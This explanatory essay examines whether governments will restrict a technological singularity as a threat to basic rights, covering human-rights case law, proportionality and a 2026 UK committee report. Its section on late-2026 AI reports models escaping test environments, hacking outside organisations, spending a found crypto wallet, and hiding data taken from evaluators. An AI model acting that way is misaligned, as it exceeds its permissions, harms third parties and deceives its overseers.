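# Will governments restrict a technological singularity as a threat to basic rights?

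## The singularity, basic rights and the ways a government can restrict a technology

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress, driven by machines that improve themselves, outruns human understanding and control. One prediction is that before this happens, governments will judge a singularity, or the superintelligent AI that would bring it about, to be unethical and a threat to basic rights, and will restrict its development for that reason. This prediction has several parts, and some of them could come true without the others.

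### What the word means

The basic argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than any human could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building it early.

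The argument depends on each improvement making the next one possible, without the gains shrinking too quickly. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's ability by 10 points and every later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The total gain will never pass 20 points. If each redesign adds at least as much as the last, the gain has no ceiling, and if the redesigns also come faster each time, the result is Good's intelligence explosion. Nobody has shown which of these cases real AI research will follow.

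The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described an event beyond which people's existing ways of predicting the world stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between humans and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. A law about AI would cover the first route but not most of the others.

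Superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though its definition varies between bills. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. An AI that did most office work but never improved itself would be transformative without being superintelligent. A superintelligence could exist without a singularity if its owners kept it confined and slow, though Vinge doubted that anyone could do this.

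Some people use the word "singularity" more loosely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told officials at the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026 that "the singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). But he also described human scientists supervising hundreds or thousands of AI experts. That would be an enormous change, but not the singularity Vinge had in mind, because humans would still be supervising.

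### What a law can reach

A legislature cannot forbid a singularity itself, because a singularity is an event. A law must target actions by people or companies, and officials must be able to tell when those actions occur. Similarly, no state outlaws epidemics, but many license the laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

Courts mostly punish people after the harm, and after a singularity they may no longer have the power to punish anyone. So a government that wants to prevent a singularity has to act earlier, by restricting AI systems, research into self-improvement, or the chips and data centres that both depend on. A precursor is a system, capability or resource that a bill restricts because it could lead to superintelligence. Lawmakers often identify precursors by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. But this means restricting things that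 are not yet dangerous, based on a forecast that the developer can dispute.

### Four claims in one prediction

The prediction combines these claims:

1. Governments judge the singularity unethical.
2. They judge it unethical because it threatens basic rights.
3. They restrict the systems and research that could lead to it.
4. The restriction works.

A state could accept any one of these and stop there. A parliament whose members believe that making a mind greater than the human one usurps the place of God would call the singularity unethical for reasons unrelated to anyone's rights. Another government might agree that superintelligence threatens the right to life and still fund the research, because its ministers expect a rival to build it anyway, or expect the cures it finds to save more lives than it endangers. A third might pass a strict ban, only for its companies to move their training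 runs to a data centre across the border.

A state could also restrict superintelligence on security grounds alone, without making any moral judgement. A defence ministry might forbid private companies to build it because foreign spies could steal it, while continuing to build its own. Such a ban would support the claim that states will restrict superintelligence, but not the claim that they will do so to protect rights. The ministry's own project might threaten those rights just as much.

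A restriction of some kind could be likely even if the predicted one is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four claims has a 70% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The chance of a restriction made for the sake of rights, whether or not it works, is about 34%, because it requires only the first three claims. Adding a 30% chance that states restrict superintelligence for some other reason brings the chance of a restriction of any kind to about 64%.

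Governments have mixed motives, so it is often hard to tell why they restrict a technology. The useful test is whether the government would have acted without the concern for rights. Official statements of purpose help a little in judging this, although politicians choose them partly to win votes. Exemptions probably help more. A ban that exempts the army and the intelligence services looks like a security measure, even if its stated purpose is to protect rights.

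### Basic rights and who owes them

Basic rights are the rights that the main human-rights treaties protect. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 includes the rights to life, privacy, political participation and an effective remedy (a way to get a violation stopped or put right). A companion treaty of the same year, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, covers work, health and a share in the benefits of science. Europe, the Americas and Africa also have regional treaties, and the European one has a court whose judgments bind the treaty's members. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is better known than any of these, but it is not a treaty.

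The United States and China lead in AI, and each has ratified only one of the two global human rights covenants. The United States ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and China ratified the one on economic and social rights. The treaty right to life is in the civil and political covenant, so an argument based on it has a different legal footing in the United States than in China.

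A singularity could threaten these rights. Vinge named human extinction as one possible result, which would be a direct threat to the right to life. The right to political participation means little if elected people no longer make the important decisions. The right to a remedy requires somebody who can obey a court order, and there may be no such person if nobody controls the system that did the harm.

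The treaties place duties on states, so they affect AI companies mainly through the states where those companies work. This is why positive obligations matter so much in this debate. A positive obligation is a state's duty to act to protect people's rights, including against private companies, and not only to refrain from violating them. A ban would limit rights too, such as a researcher's freedom to publish or a patient's claim to the benefits of science. Lawyers weigh such limits with the proportionality test, which requires that a limit be lawful, serve a legitimate aim, be necessary, and not do more harm than it prevents.

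### From disclosure to prohibition

"Restrict" can mean anything from a reporting form to a permanent ban. The table runs from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Form of restriction | What a developer must do | What a developer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Report facts such as accidents and safety plans | Build and release anything |
| Testing | Run set tests, or let outsiders run them | Build anything, and release what passes |
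| Licensing | Get a regulator's permission before training or release | Build or release what the regulator approves |
| Moratorium (pause) | Stop until a date or until a stated condition is met | Start again afterwards |
| Prohibition of a use | Never put AI to a named purpose | Build the same system for other purposes |
| Prohibition of a capability | Never build a system that can do a named thing | Build systems that cannot do it |

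The order is only rough, because a pause on all training hurts a company more, while it lasts, than a permanent ban on one minor use. A licence with conditions nobody can meet is a ban in practice, and so is a pause that ends only when scientists agree on something, if they never do.

Banning particular uses also does little against a singularity. In Good's argument, the danger lies in what the machine can do, and people may lose control of a system that redesigns itself inside a laboratory before anyone uses it. A ban on the capability addresses this danger much better, but it is the hardest restriction to write, because lawmakers have to define the capability in advance and a developer may not know what a model can do until training ends.

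Lawmakers can combine these forms. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. MeriTalk (2026) reported that the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Superintelligence would stay illegal after the pause ended.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

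AI already does a large part of AI research, at least at one leading company. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the share was under 1% in February and that Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the degree of automation. Because the company used its own model to assess its own model, the 26% is best read as a rough estimate.

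Outside evidence came on November 5 from METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Part of Good's loop is therefore running, but METR found that human researchers remain in control, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Anthropic redacted much of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid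 Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Control over these systems has already failed on a smaller scale. In July 2026 OpenAI said that two of its most capable models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that the models were pursuing a high score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's later technical report traced the behaviour back more than two months and blamed failures of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its makers intend) and security equally (CyberScoop). Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during evaluations, and Meta admitted to a similar case (MeriTalk). Sanders' office cited these incidents as the reason for its bill.

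By September 26 OpenAI had warned over 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In October it published four more incidents, all from June, and rated two of them critical. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian report, describes them. One model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online. Another got into an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not tell its evaluators. A third got around a block on a government website to take 24 years of data on hospital beds.

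None of this required superintelligence, since skilled human hackers do the same things. It should worry a regulator more that OpenAI discovered three of the four June incidents only in August or September, because a disclosure duty, the weakest form of restriction, cannot make a company report what it has not yet noticed.

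## Whether human-rights law obliges states to prevent superintelligence

Governments might come to see superintelligence as a threat to basic rights because their voters or ministers think it is one. Some lawyers go further and argue that human-rights law already obliges governments to act. The argument starts from the right to life:

1. States must protect life against foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
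2. Superintelligence is a foreseeable threat to life.
3. Measures weaker than restricting its development would not be enough.
4. States must therefore restrict its development.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, defends most of this in detail. It concludes that states must regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. It leaves open what form the regulation should take, so it does not claim that states must ban anything.

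### The duty to protect people from companies

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights recognises everyone's right to life and requires the law to protect it. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, wrote in its *General comment No. 36* (2018) that states must protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private persons and entities, and that a state can violate the article even if nobody dies. The duty also covers companies whose activities have a direct and foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad. This matters for AI because a disaster that starts in a Californian data centre could also kill people outside the United States.

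European law is similar. The barrister Louise Hooper told the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 that the state is the "duty bearer" for human rights and would be responsible if private companies breached them (transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025).

So the first premise is fairly well supported, but it has limits. The Committee asks only for reasonable measures that do not put "disproportionate burdens" on the state. Its general comments carry weight with courts but do not bind governments. When the Committee circulated a draft of this one in 2017, the United States objected to the duty to control private companies and the duty towards people abroad.

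A government that builds superintelligence itself faces a stricter rule, the duty not to take life arbitrarily. Druzin and colleagues argue that if nobody can design such a system to respect the right to life, the state has to ask whether its programme is lawful at all. A ban that exempts the army would therefore be hard to defend on right-to-life grounds, since the state would be creating the danger the ban is meant to prevent.

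### A laboratory that expects disaster

The European Court of Human Rights set out its best-known test for the duty to protect life in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher had become obsessed with one of his pupils, and after a series of warnings to the police he shot the boy and killed his father. The Court held that when the authorities know, or ought to know, that someone's crimes pose a "real and immediate risk" to the lives of one or more identified people, they must take steps within their powers that might reasonably avoid the risk.

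In *Osman v. United Kingdom*, the family argued that the police could have searched the teacher's home or had him detained under mental health law. The Court rejected this argument because it could not reasonably be said that these measures would have stopped him.

Suppose that a laboratory in London is trying to build superintelligence, and that its staff put the risk of human extinction within ten years above 10%. (Some insiders give estimates this high.) A woman in Leeds then asks the Court to rule that Britain has failed to protect her life.

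She can probably prove that the government knew of the danger. If the staff have published their estimate, ministers can hardly claim they never heard of it. The White House's 2023 plan for AI research also listed existential risk from self-modifying AI among the long-term risks. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

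It is much harder to prove that the risk is real. The staff's figure is an opinion, and judges would want to know what supports it. Experts also disagree widely. At a second hearing on the same December day, an MP asked two professors to rate, from one to ten, how worried they were about superintelligence as a threat to the right to life. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that his answer was "eleven". Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, said four or five, but added that the danger deserved attention whether or not he was right.

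If the judges did accept the figure, the risk would be far above what safety law normally tolerates. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, about a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 a year that Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats as the most the public should have to tolerate from an industrial hazard. But the *Osman* test also requires the risk to be immediate, and judges wrote it for a case involving a gunman who might strike within days.

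The claim fails on two other elements. The woman is in no more danger than anyone else on Earth, so she is not an identified victim. And the laboratory is not committing a crime, because training an AI model is legal.

The government would also argue that it had no reasonable measure to take. Parliament could close the laboratory, but ministers would say that a rival abroad would build the same system a year later. The Osman family lost on a similar point, that a state does not breach its duty by omitting a step that would not have saved anyone.

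### Rubbish tips, toxic waste and the climate

Later rulings fix several of these problems. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried nearby homes, killing 39 people. An expert report had warned the authorities two years earlier. The Court found a violation of the right to life, although nobody had threatened a particular person. It treated the tip as a dangerous activity and held that states must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of such activities. It also treated the danger as immediate, even though the gas had been building up for years.

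A laboratory building superintelligence is more like the rubbish tip than the gunman. If judges accepted that comparison, the woman in Leeds would no longer need to show a crime, and she would have a stronger argument that the risk was immediate. But experts understood methane well enough to explain how it would explode and how to vent it, and nobody can describe the danger from superintelligence that precisely.

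The climate case *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024) helps answer the government's point about foreign rivals. An association of older Swiss women argued that their country was doing too little about global warming, and the Court agreed. Switzerland could not excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions. The association had to show only that the missing measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that they would have prevented it. On this reasoning, Britain could not defend itself just by saying that China might build superintelligence anyway.

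In other ways the climate case weakens the claim. The Court let the association sue but rejected the individual women's complaints because none had shown that warming exposed her to especially intense harm. It also decided the case under the right to private and family life, and said the right to life applies only when a threat is serious, genuine, sufficiently ascertainable and close enough in time. The Court could also rely on climate reports whose findings governments had approved, whereas there is no comparably strong scientific consensus on superintelligence.

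The most helpful ruling on uncertainty is the European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades, people had dumped, buried and burned waste on private land in Campania, often on behalf of organised crime. About 2.9 million people live in the area, where cancer rates had risen, according to the Court's press release, *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping* (2025). FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025) calls this the first judgment in which the Court found that pollution had violated the right to life.

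Italy still had a duty even though scientists were unsure exactly how the pollution had affected a given applicant's health, as Gentimir (2025) summarises the reasoning. Heri (2025) calls this a risk-based approach to causation. It departs greatly from *Osman*, because people can now win without tracing their own illness to the waste.

But the judges in that case knew that the waste was there and that it was toxic. They were unsure how much harm it did and to whom. Superintelligence is more uncertain, because nobody has built it and experts disagree about whether it would be dangerous. The European Court of Human Rights also kept its limit on who can sue, rejecting complaints from associations and from people who lived outside the officially listed municipalities. A rogue superintelligence would endanger everyone on Earth, and it is unclear whether the Court would then treat everyone as a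 victim or no one.

The closest older case about a small chance of catastrophe is *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), in which people living near a nuclear power station challenged the renewal of its licence. They lost because they could not show that the station put them in specific and imminent danger. The case was about access to a court, so it does not settle what the right to life requires, but the woman in Leeds would face the same objection.

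The UN Human Rights Committee has been more willing to consider future threats. Druzin and colleagues cite its decision in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which Torres Strait islanders complained about rising seas, as evidence that threats 10 to 15 years away can count. The Committee did consider threats that distant. It found violations of other rights but not of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders or move them. The decision's relevance to superintelligence depends on whether this reasoning carries over. A government can watch the sea rise and build walls, but it may get no such warning from a system that improves itself inside a laboratory, and people cannot move away from such a system.

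### What precaution adds

Druzin and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle to deal with uncertainty about the threat. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, states agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The three professors argue that this principle now belongs to general international law and that it shapes the right to life. They quote a diplomat from Vanuatu who told the climate negotiations in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," and say that waiting for proof makes no sense if the proof would be the catastrophe itself.

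Those who argue that states must take precautions have some good legal authority. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states must apply the precautionary approach to greenhouse gas pollution of the oceans. The UN Human Rights Committee also mentions precaution in its comment on the right to life, but only in a paragraph about the environment.

Their own footnotes contain much of the case against their argument. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had accepted the precautionary principle as part of general international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to hold that a precautionary approach shifts the burden of proof to whoever runs the dangerous activity. Some scholars think the principle applies only to the environment. Lawyers also disagree about whether it obliges states to act or only excuses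 them if they do.

Critics add that precaution has drawbacks too. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that the benefits of AI are certain and substantial, while there is no consensus that the existential risk exists, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle who nonetheless accepts a large margin of safety for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good reply to McGinnis, but it does not justify a ban, because Sunstein also wants regulators to choose the cheapest measure that achieves the goal, which could well be licensing.

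The case that a state *may* restrict superintelligence is much stronger than the case that it *must*. In a 2001 dispute about asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that stopped imports of dangerous AI systems could use the same defence.

### Why a duty to regulate is not a duty to ban

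A court that finds a duty to protect life usually leaves the choice of means to the government. In the Campania case, the Court told Italy to produce a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform within two years. In the climate case, it gave Switzerland little freedom over whether to set serious targets but a lot of freedom over how to meet them. A British government that lost the laboratory case could probably comply by creating a licensing system.

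Anyone arguing that human-rights law requires a ban has to prove that licensing would not work. Yampolskiy's evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights comes close to this argument. He said that no AI company had published even a rigorous blog post on how it would control superintelligence, and that the best course was never to build it. If he is right, a regulator could not honestly grant any company a licence to build it.

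The UN Human Rights Committee has called for more than regulation of some technologies. It wrote that states should not develop and put into operation autonomous weapons that lack human judgment unless their use is shown to respect the right to life. It added that states must refrain from developing weapons of mass destruction, because these are indiscriminate and can destroy life on a catastrophic scale. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence can build on both passages. Although superintelligence is not a weapon, the Committee objects to nuclear weapons because of what they do to people, and extinction would be worse. The obvious counterargument is that a superintelligence might also cure diseases, while nuclear weapons have no use except as weapons.

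### Arguments that do not need extinction

People who doubt that AI will kill everyone may still object to superintelligence for other reasons, some of which are far less speculative.

The argument from self-government starts with Article 25 of the covenant, which gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through representatives they choose. If ministers who followed a superintelligence's advice always did better than those who ignored it, after a few years voters would be choosing between politicians who all did what the machine recommended. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, asks whether the human legal order would still be sovereign in such a world. He points out that licences, fines and lawsuits all assume that the state can compel obedience, and that a true superintelligence might evade any attempt to constrain it.

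One objection is that democracies already delegate power. Central banks set interest rates and judges strike down laws, and few people think this violates their right to vote. But a parliament can change the central bank's mandate. The argument is therefore strongest against systems that people could not replace or switch off, and weak against a superintelligence that only answers scientific questions under guard. Chesterman does not want a total ban. He thinks outlawing intelligence would be folly, though he also thinks surrendering judgment to it would be suicide.

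Unlike safety arguments, the argument from domination applies even to a perfectly safe superintelligence. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that a person is unfree when someone else can interfere in their life at will, even if the other person never does. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. On this view, a safe superintelligence would still wrong people if it, or the company that owned it, could do what it liked with them. Solving the technical problem of control might make this worse, because the owner would then have an enormously powerful system that obeyed it completely.

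Consent is the natural remedy for domination. Chesterman reports that in late 2025 some 68,000 people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". Because these are separate conditions, the signatories would keep the ban in place for a safe system that people did not want.

Consent is hard to turn into law, however. If everyone had to agree, one person could block any new technology, or any ban on it. A majority vote is more practical, but voters in one country cannot consent for people in another who would run the same risk. The European Court of Human Rights has recognised a more modest right to risk assessment and information. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a case about industrial pollution, it found a violation because the state had not seriously assessed the risks or informed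 the public. Such a right would at least give people information on which to base a vote.

The economic argument has the most evidence but supports a ban the least. Yampolskiy told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that prediction markets point to AI matching humans at any computer-based job between 2027 and 2030, and that this could cause unprecedented unemployment. He also warned that companies can take decades to adopt a technology that already works. Mollick expected work to change greatly even if all AI development stopped immediately.

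The companion covenant on economic and social rights protects the right to work and to an adequate standard of living, but it does not guarantee anyone a particular job. Governments can protect incomes through taxes, benefits and retraining. Transformative AI in general threatens jobs, so a ban that covered only superintelligence would leave most of the threat in place.

### Rights on the other side

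Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and obliges states to respect the freedom that research needs. States may limit these rights by law to promote the general welfare. A ban on one kind of AI system could meet that condition more easily than a ban on a whole field of study.

Freedom of expression protects researchers who publish their work. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows states to limit this freedom to protect other people's rights, national security, public order and public health. American law is stricter about such limits. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court accepted that the government can regulate what code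 does if the rule serves a substantial interest and is not aimed at suppressing ideas.

A law against training very large models would have a fair chance of passing this test, because running a data centre for three months is hard to describe as speech. A law against publishing a paper on self-improving AI would probably fail. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are somewhere in between, because people can publish them like a text but don't read them to learn what the author thinks.

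Companies would also object that restrictions violate their property rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains no right to property, but the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights does, and the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A ban on one use of a data centre would be easier to defend than a seizure, since the owner could still rent out the computers for weather forecasting or drug research.

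The most serious competing right is the right to life, because advanced AI might save people. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, using invented figures, that superintelligence would prevent a tenth of these deaths and that a ban would delay it by ten years. Over that decade, 60 million people would die whom superintelligence would have saved. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so the ban would save more lives than it loses, on average, if it removed an extinction risk of more than about 0.7%. If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, that threshold rises to about 3.7%.

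The calculation favours building by ignoring future generations, and favours the ban by assuming that it would remove the risk instead of postponing it. Narrower AI could also save some of the lives that the calculation counts as lost under a ban. Yampolskiy pointed to Google DeepMind's work on protein structures as proof that specialised systems can deliver large medical benefits without general superintelligence.

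The law leans somewhat towards preventing the danger, even when the expected deaths on the two sides are close, because courts do not add up expected deaths like this. A state that ignores a known danger can lose in court, but a person has no legal claim to a medicine that nobody has invented yet.

### A ban and a licence under the proportionality test

Proportionality is the usual test for settling such conflicts. The table applies the test's four steps to a permanent ban on building superintelligence and to a licensing requirement for the largest training runs.

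| Step | Prohibition | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Difficult, because developers must know in advance what is forbidden | Easier, because a limit on training compute is measurable |
| Legitimate aim | Protecting life and self-government | The same |
| Necessary | Only if no weaker measure would protect people | Probably, because disclosure leaves the decision to the developer |
| Balance | Depends on the size of the risk and on what only superintelligence could provide | Favourable on most assumptions, though it adds delay and may favour large companies |

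A banned capability that is hard to define creates a legal problem, because courts dislike criminal penalties for conduct that people cannot identify beforehand. Chesterman doubts that lawmakers can state in computing terms when a machine becomes too much like a human mind. They could ban precursors instead, but that would forbid many harmless systems and worsen the balance between the ban's benefits and harms.

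The two sides disagree mainly about necessity. Licensing is enough if inspectors can tell a safe system from a dangerous one before it can do harm. If they cannot, a licence is only a guess that the system is safe. Mollick told the MPs that regulators should respond quickly to harms as they appear, because nobody can predict them all. That is sensible advice for chatbots in schools, but it would fail for a harm that left nobody able to respond.

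A ban must also be effective. Chesterman thinks that prohibition alone rarely stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or offshore, although he lists human cloning and biological and chemical weapons as existing red lines. A ban that only moves the research to a less careful country limits rights without protecting anyone. Strict enforcement might prevent this, but it could require surveillance that limits privacy, which judges would also have to weigh.

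Licensing would therefore pass in most countries today. A ban could also pass if it covered only the most capable systems, left narrow AI alone, and included regular reviews or an end condition. The moratorium that the 68,000 signatories asked for is easier to justify than a permanent prohibition because it would last only as long as the reason for it. The case for either would get stronger if AI systems kept failing safety tests, and weaker if researchers found a reliable way to control them.

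### What governments owe and what they do

Legal scholars have linked existential risk to human rights since at least 2018, when Voeneky published *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks*. Their arguments can show that a state ought to regulate superintelligence, and that it may ban it if the evidence supports a ban, but not that any state will do either.

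Enforcement is weakest in the countries with the leading AI laboratories. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it declared that people could not enforce the main articles directly in American courts. It never joined the protocol that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. Another country could bring a complaint against the United States, but the Committee can only make recommendations. China has not ratified the covenant.

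European judges have more power, but they act late. The dumping in Campania went on for decades before the Court ruled on it, and Italy has until April 2027 to carry out the measures. That delay was terrible for residents, and a similar delay in a case about a singularity could make the judgment pointless.

The law can still influence undecided governments. A minister who wants to restrict superintelligence can cite the right to life in defence if a company sues, and campaigners can use the courts to make officials explain what they know about the risk. A government that wants to build superintelligence will find the law much easier to ignore. In its comment on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee told states to stop developing nuclear weapons and to destroy the ones they have, but no nuclear-armed state has given them up since.

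## What human-rights bodies and rights-based AI laws have said so far

Human-rights law leaves governments mostly free to choose between banning superintelligence and licensing it. The clearest sign that an official body sees superintelligence as a rights problem is *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a report that Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights published in September 2026, nine months after questioning Yampolskiy and Mollick. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the report recommends prohibiting the development of superintelligence.

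The committee checks government bills for their effect on human rights. Its 12 members come from both Houses of Parliament: six Labour members, three Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats and one crossbencher, who belongs to no party. It can call witnesses and make recommendations, which ministers do not have to follow.

### A ban inside a much broader report

The committee wants an AI bill that would ban uses of AI such as subliminal techniques, guessing people's emotions, and the misuse of profiling or biometric data. According to Mondaq, the bill would also ban the development of very powerful systems such as superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The stated reason is that these systems may be able to evade effective human control. The details would depend on a public consultation.

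Including AGI makes this proposal much broader than a ban on superintelligence alone. Several AI companies openly aim to build AGI, so a flat ban would outlaw their main goal in Britain. But the words about evading control could also be read as a condition, limiting the ban to systems that people could not reliably control. A company could then argue that its AGI was safe enough to build, and the ban would work more like a licensing system. The consultation would have to settle which version Parliament should pass.

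The ban does not seem to have been the committee's main concern. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), never mentions AGI or superintelligence. In it, the committee's chair, Labour MP Alex Sobel, says the issue is fundamentally about people knowing when AI is used in decisions about them and being able to get redress. Another law firm's summary, Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, lists the proposed bans on subliminal techniques, emotional inference and biometrics but omits the superintelligence ban.

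According to its contents list, the Joint Committee on Human Rights report has a chapter on human-rights issues that gives equality and privacy about three pages each and the right to a remedy one. All other rights share about four pages, and the right to life has no heading of its own. A two-page section called "Rapid multiplication of risks" comes much later, in a chapter on gaps in existing protections.

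The report does discuss loss of control. According to Mondaq, it warns that AI systems can ignore or override instructions and spread harm quickly, and it cites as evidence OpenAI's July 2026 security incident, in which models escaped from a test. The committee's witnesses did not have a real case like this in December 2025.

Most of its other proposals amount to licensing. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and a new regulator could block a launch or order a product off the market. Developers of powerful models would have to submit them to the AI Security Institute, a government body that now tests models only when companies agree. These powers could keep a superintelligence off the market, but only the proposed ban on development would stop a company from building one.

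### What the witnesses asked for

Human extinction came up early in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry into AI. Lord Alton, then the committee's chair, opened a hearing with warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as he recounts in *Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Alton, 2025). But the early witnesses also included Big Brother Watch and Privacy International, which campaign against surveillance. The committee later heard from Google, Meta, Microsoft and the data protection regulator, and ended its hearings in February 2026 with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Members raised existential risk at that last session too, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

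At the December hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a member asked Yampolskiy and Mollick which two things the committee should recommend. Yampolskiy said Britain should declare uncontrolled general superintelligence a national security threat, because it could kill people, and ban its development. This would in effect be a moratorium with a very demanding end condition, since research could restart only if someone found a way to control such a system indefinitely.

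He gave a human-rights committee an argument based on security. Security and rights overlap here, because a system that kills people also violates their right to life. But a government could adopt his whole proposal without mentioning rights.

Yampolskiy also suggested how officials might recognise the dangerous research. He said a general superintelligence would need very diverse training data, whereas a narrow system for biology could learn from DNA data alone. A law could therefore treat broad training data as a precursor to superintelligence. But ordinary chatbots also learn from very broad data, so the law would cover many products already on sale. Yampolskiy accepted that such measures would at best delay the problem.

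Mollick wanted a body that follows the newest models closely and makes policy quickly, along with public investment in a few useful applications, such as AI tutors. To show how hard AI is to predict, he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that in 2022 some of the world's best forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and industry insiders gave it 8%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in 2025. The example supports his case for flexible rules, but it also weakens the case for waiting, because AI improved faster than expected.

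Professors Mollick and Yampolskiy agreed that companies could not regulate themselves. Mollick pointed to their profit motive and the range of AI's effects, while Yampolskiy said that even well-meaning companies did not know how to control what they were building. In its report, the committee proposes both a ban similar to Yampolskiy's and a specialist regulator similar to Mollick's. The regulator would take time to set up because it needs an Act of Parliament.

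### The government's answer

British governments normally reply to committee reports within two months. This reply was due by 14 November 2026, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed "with no commitments". Ministers may have sent no reply, or one that promised nothing. Governments often answer committees late, so a missed deadline alone would not show that ministers have rejected the ban.

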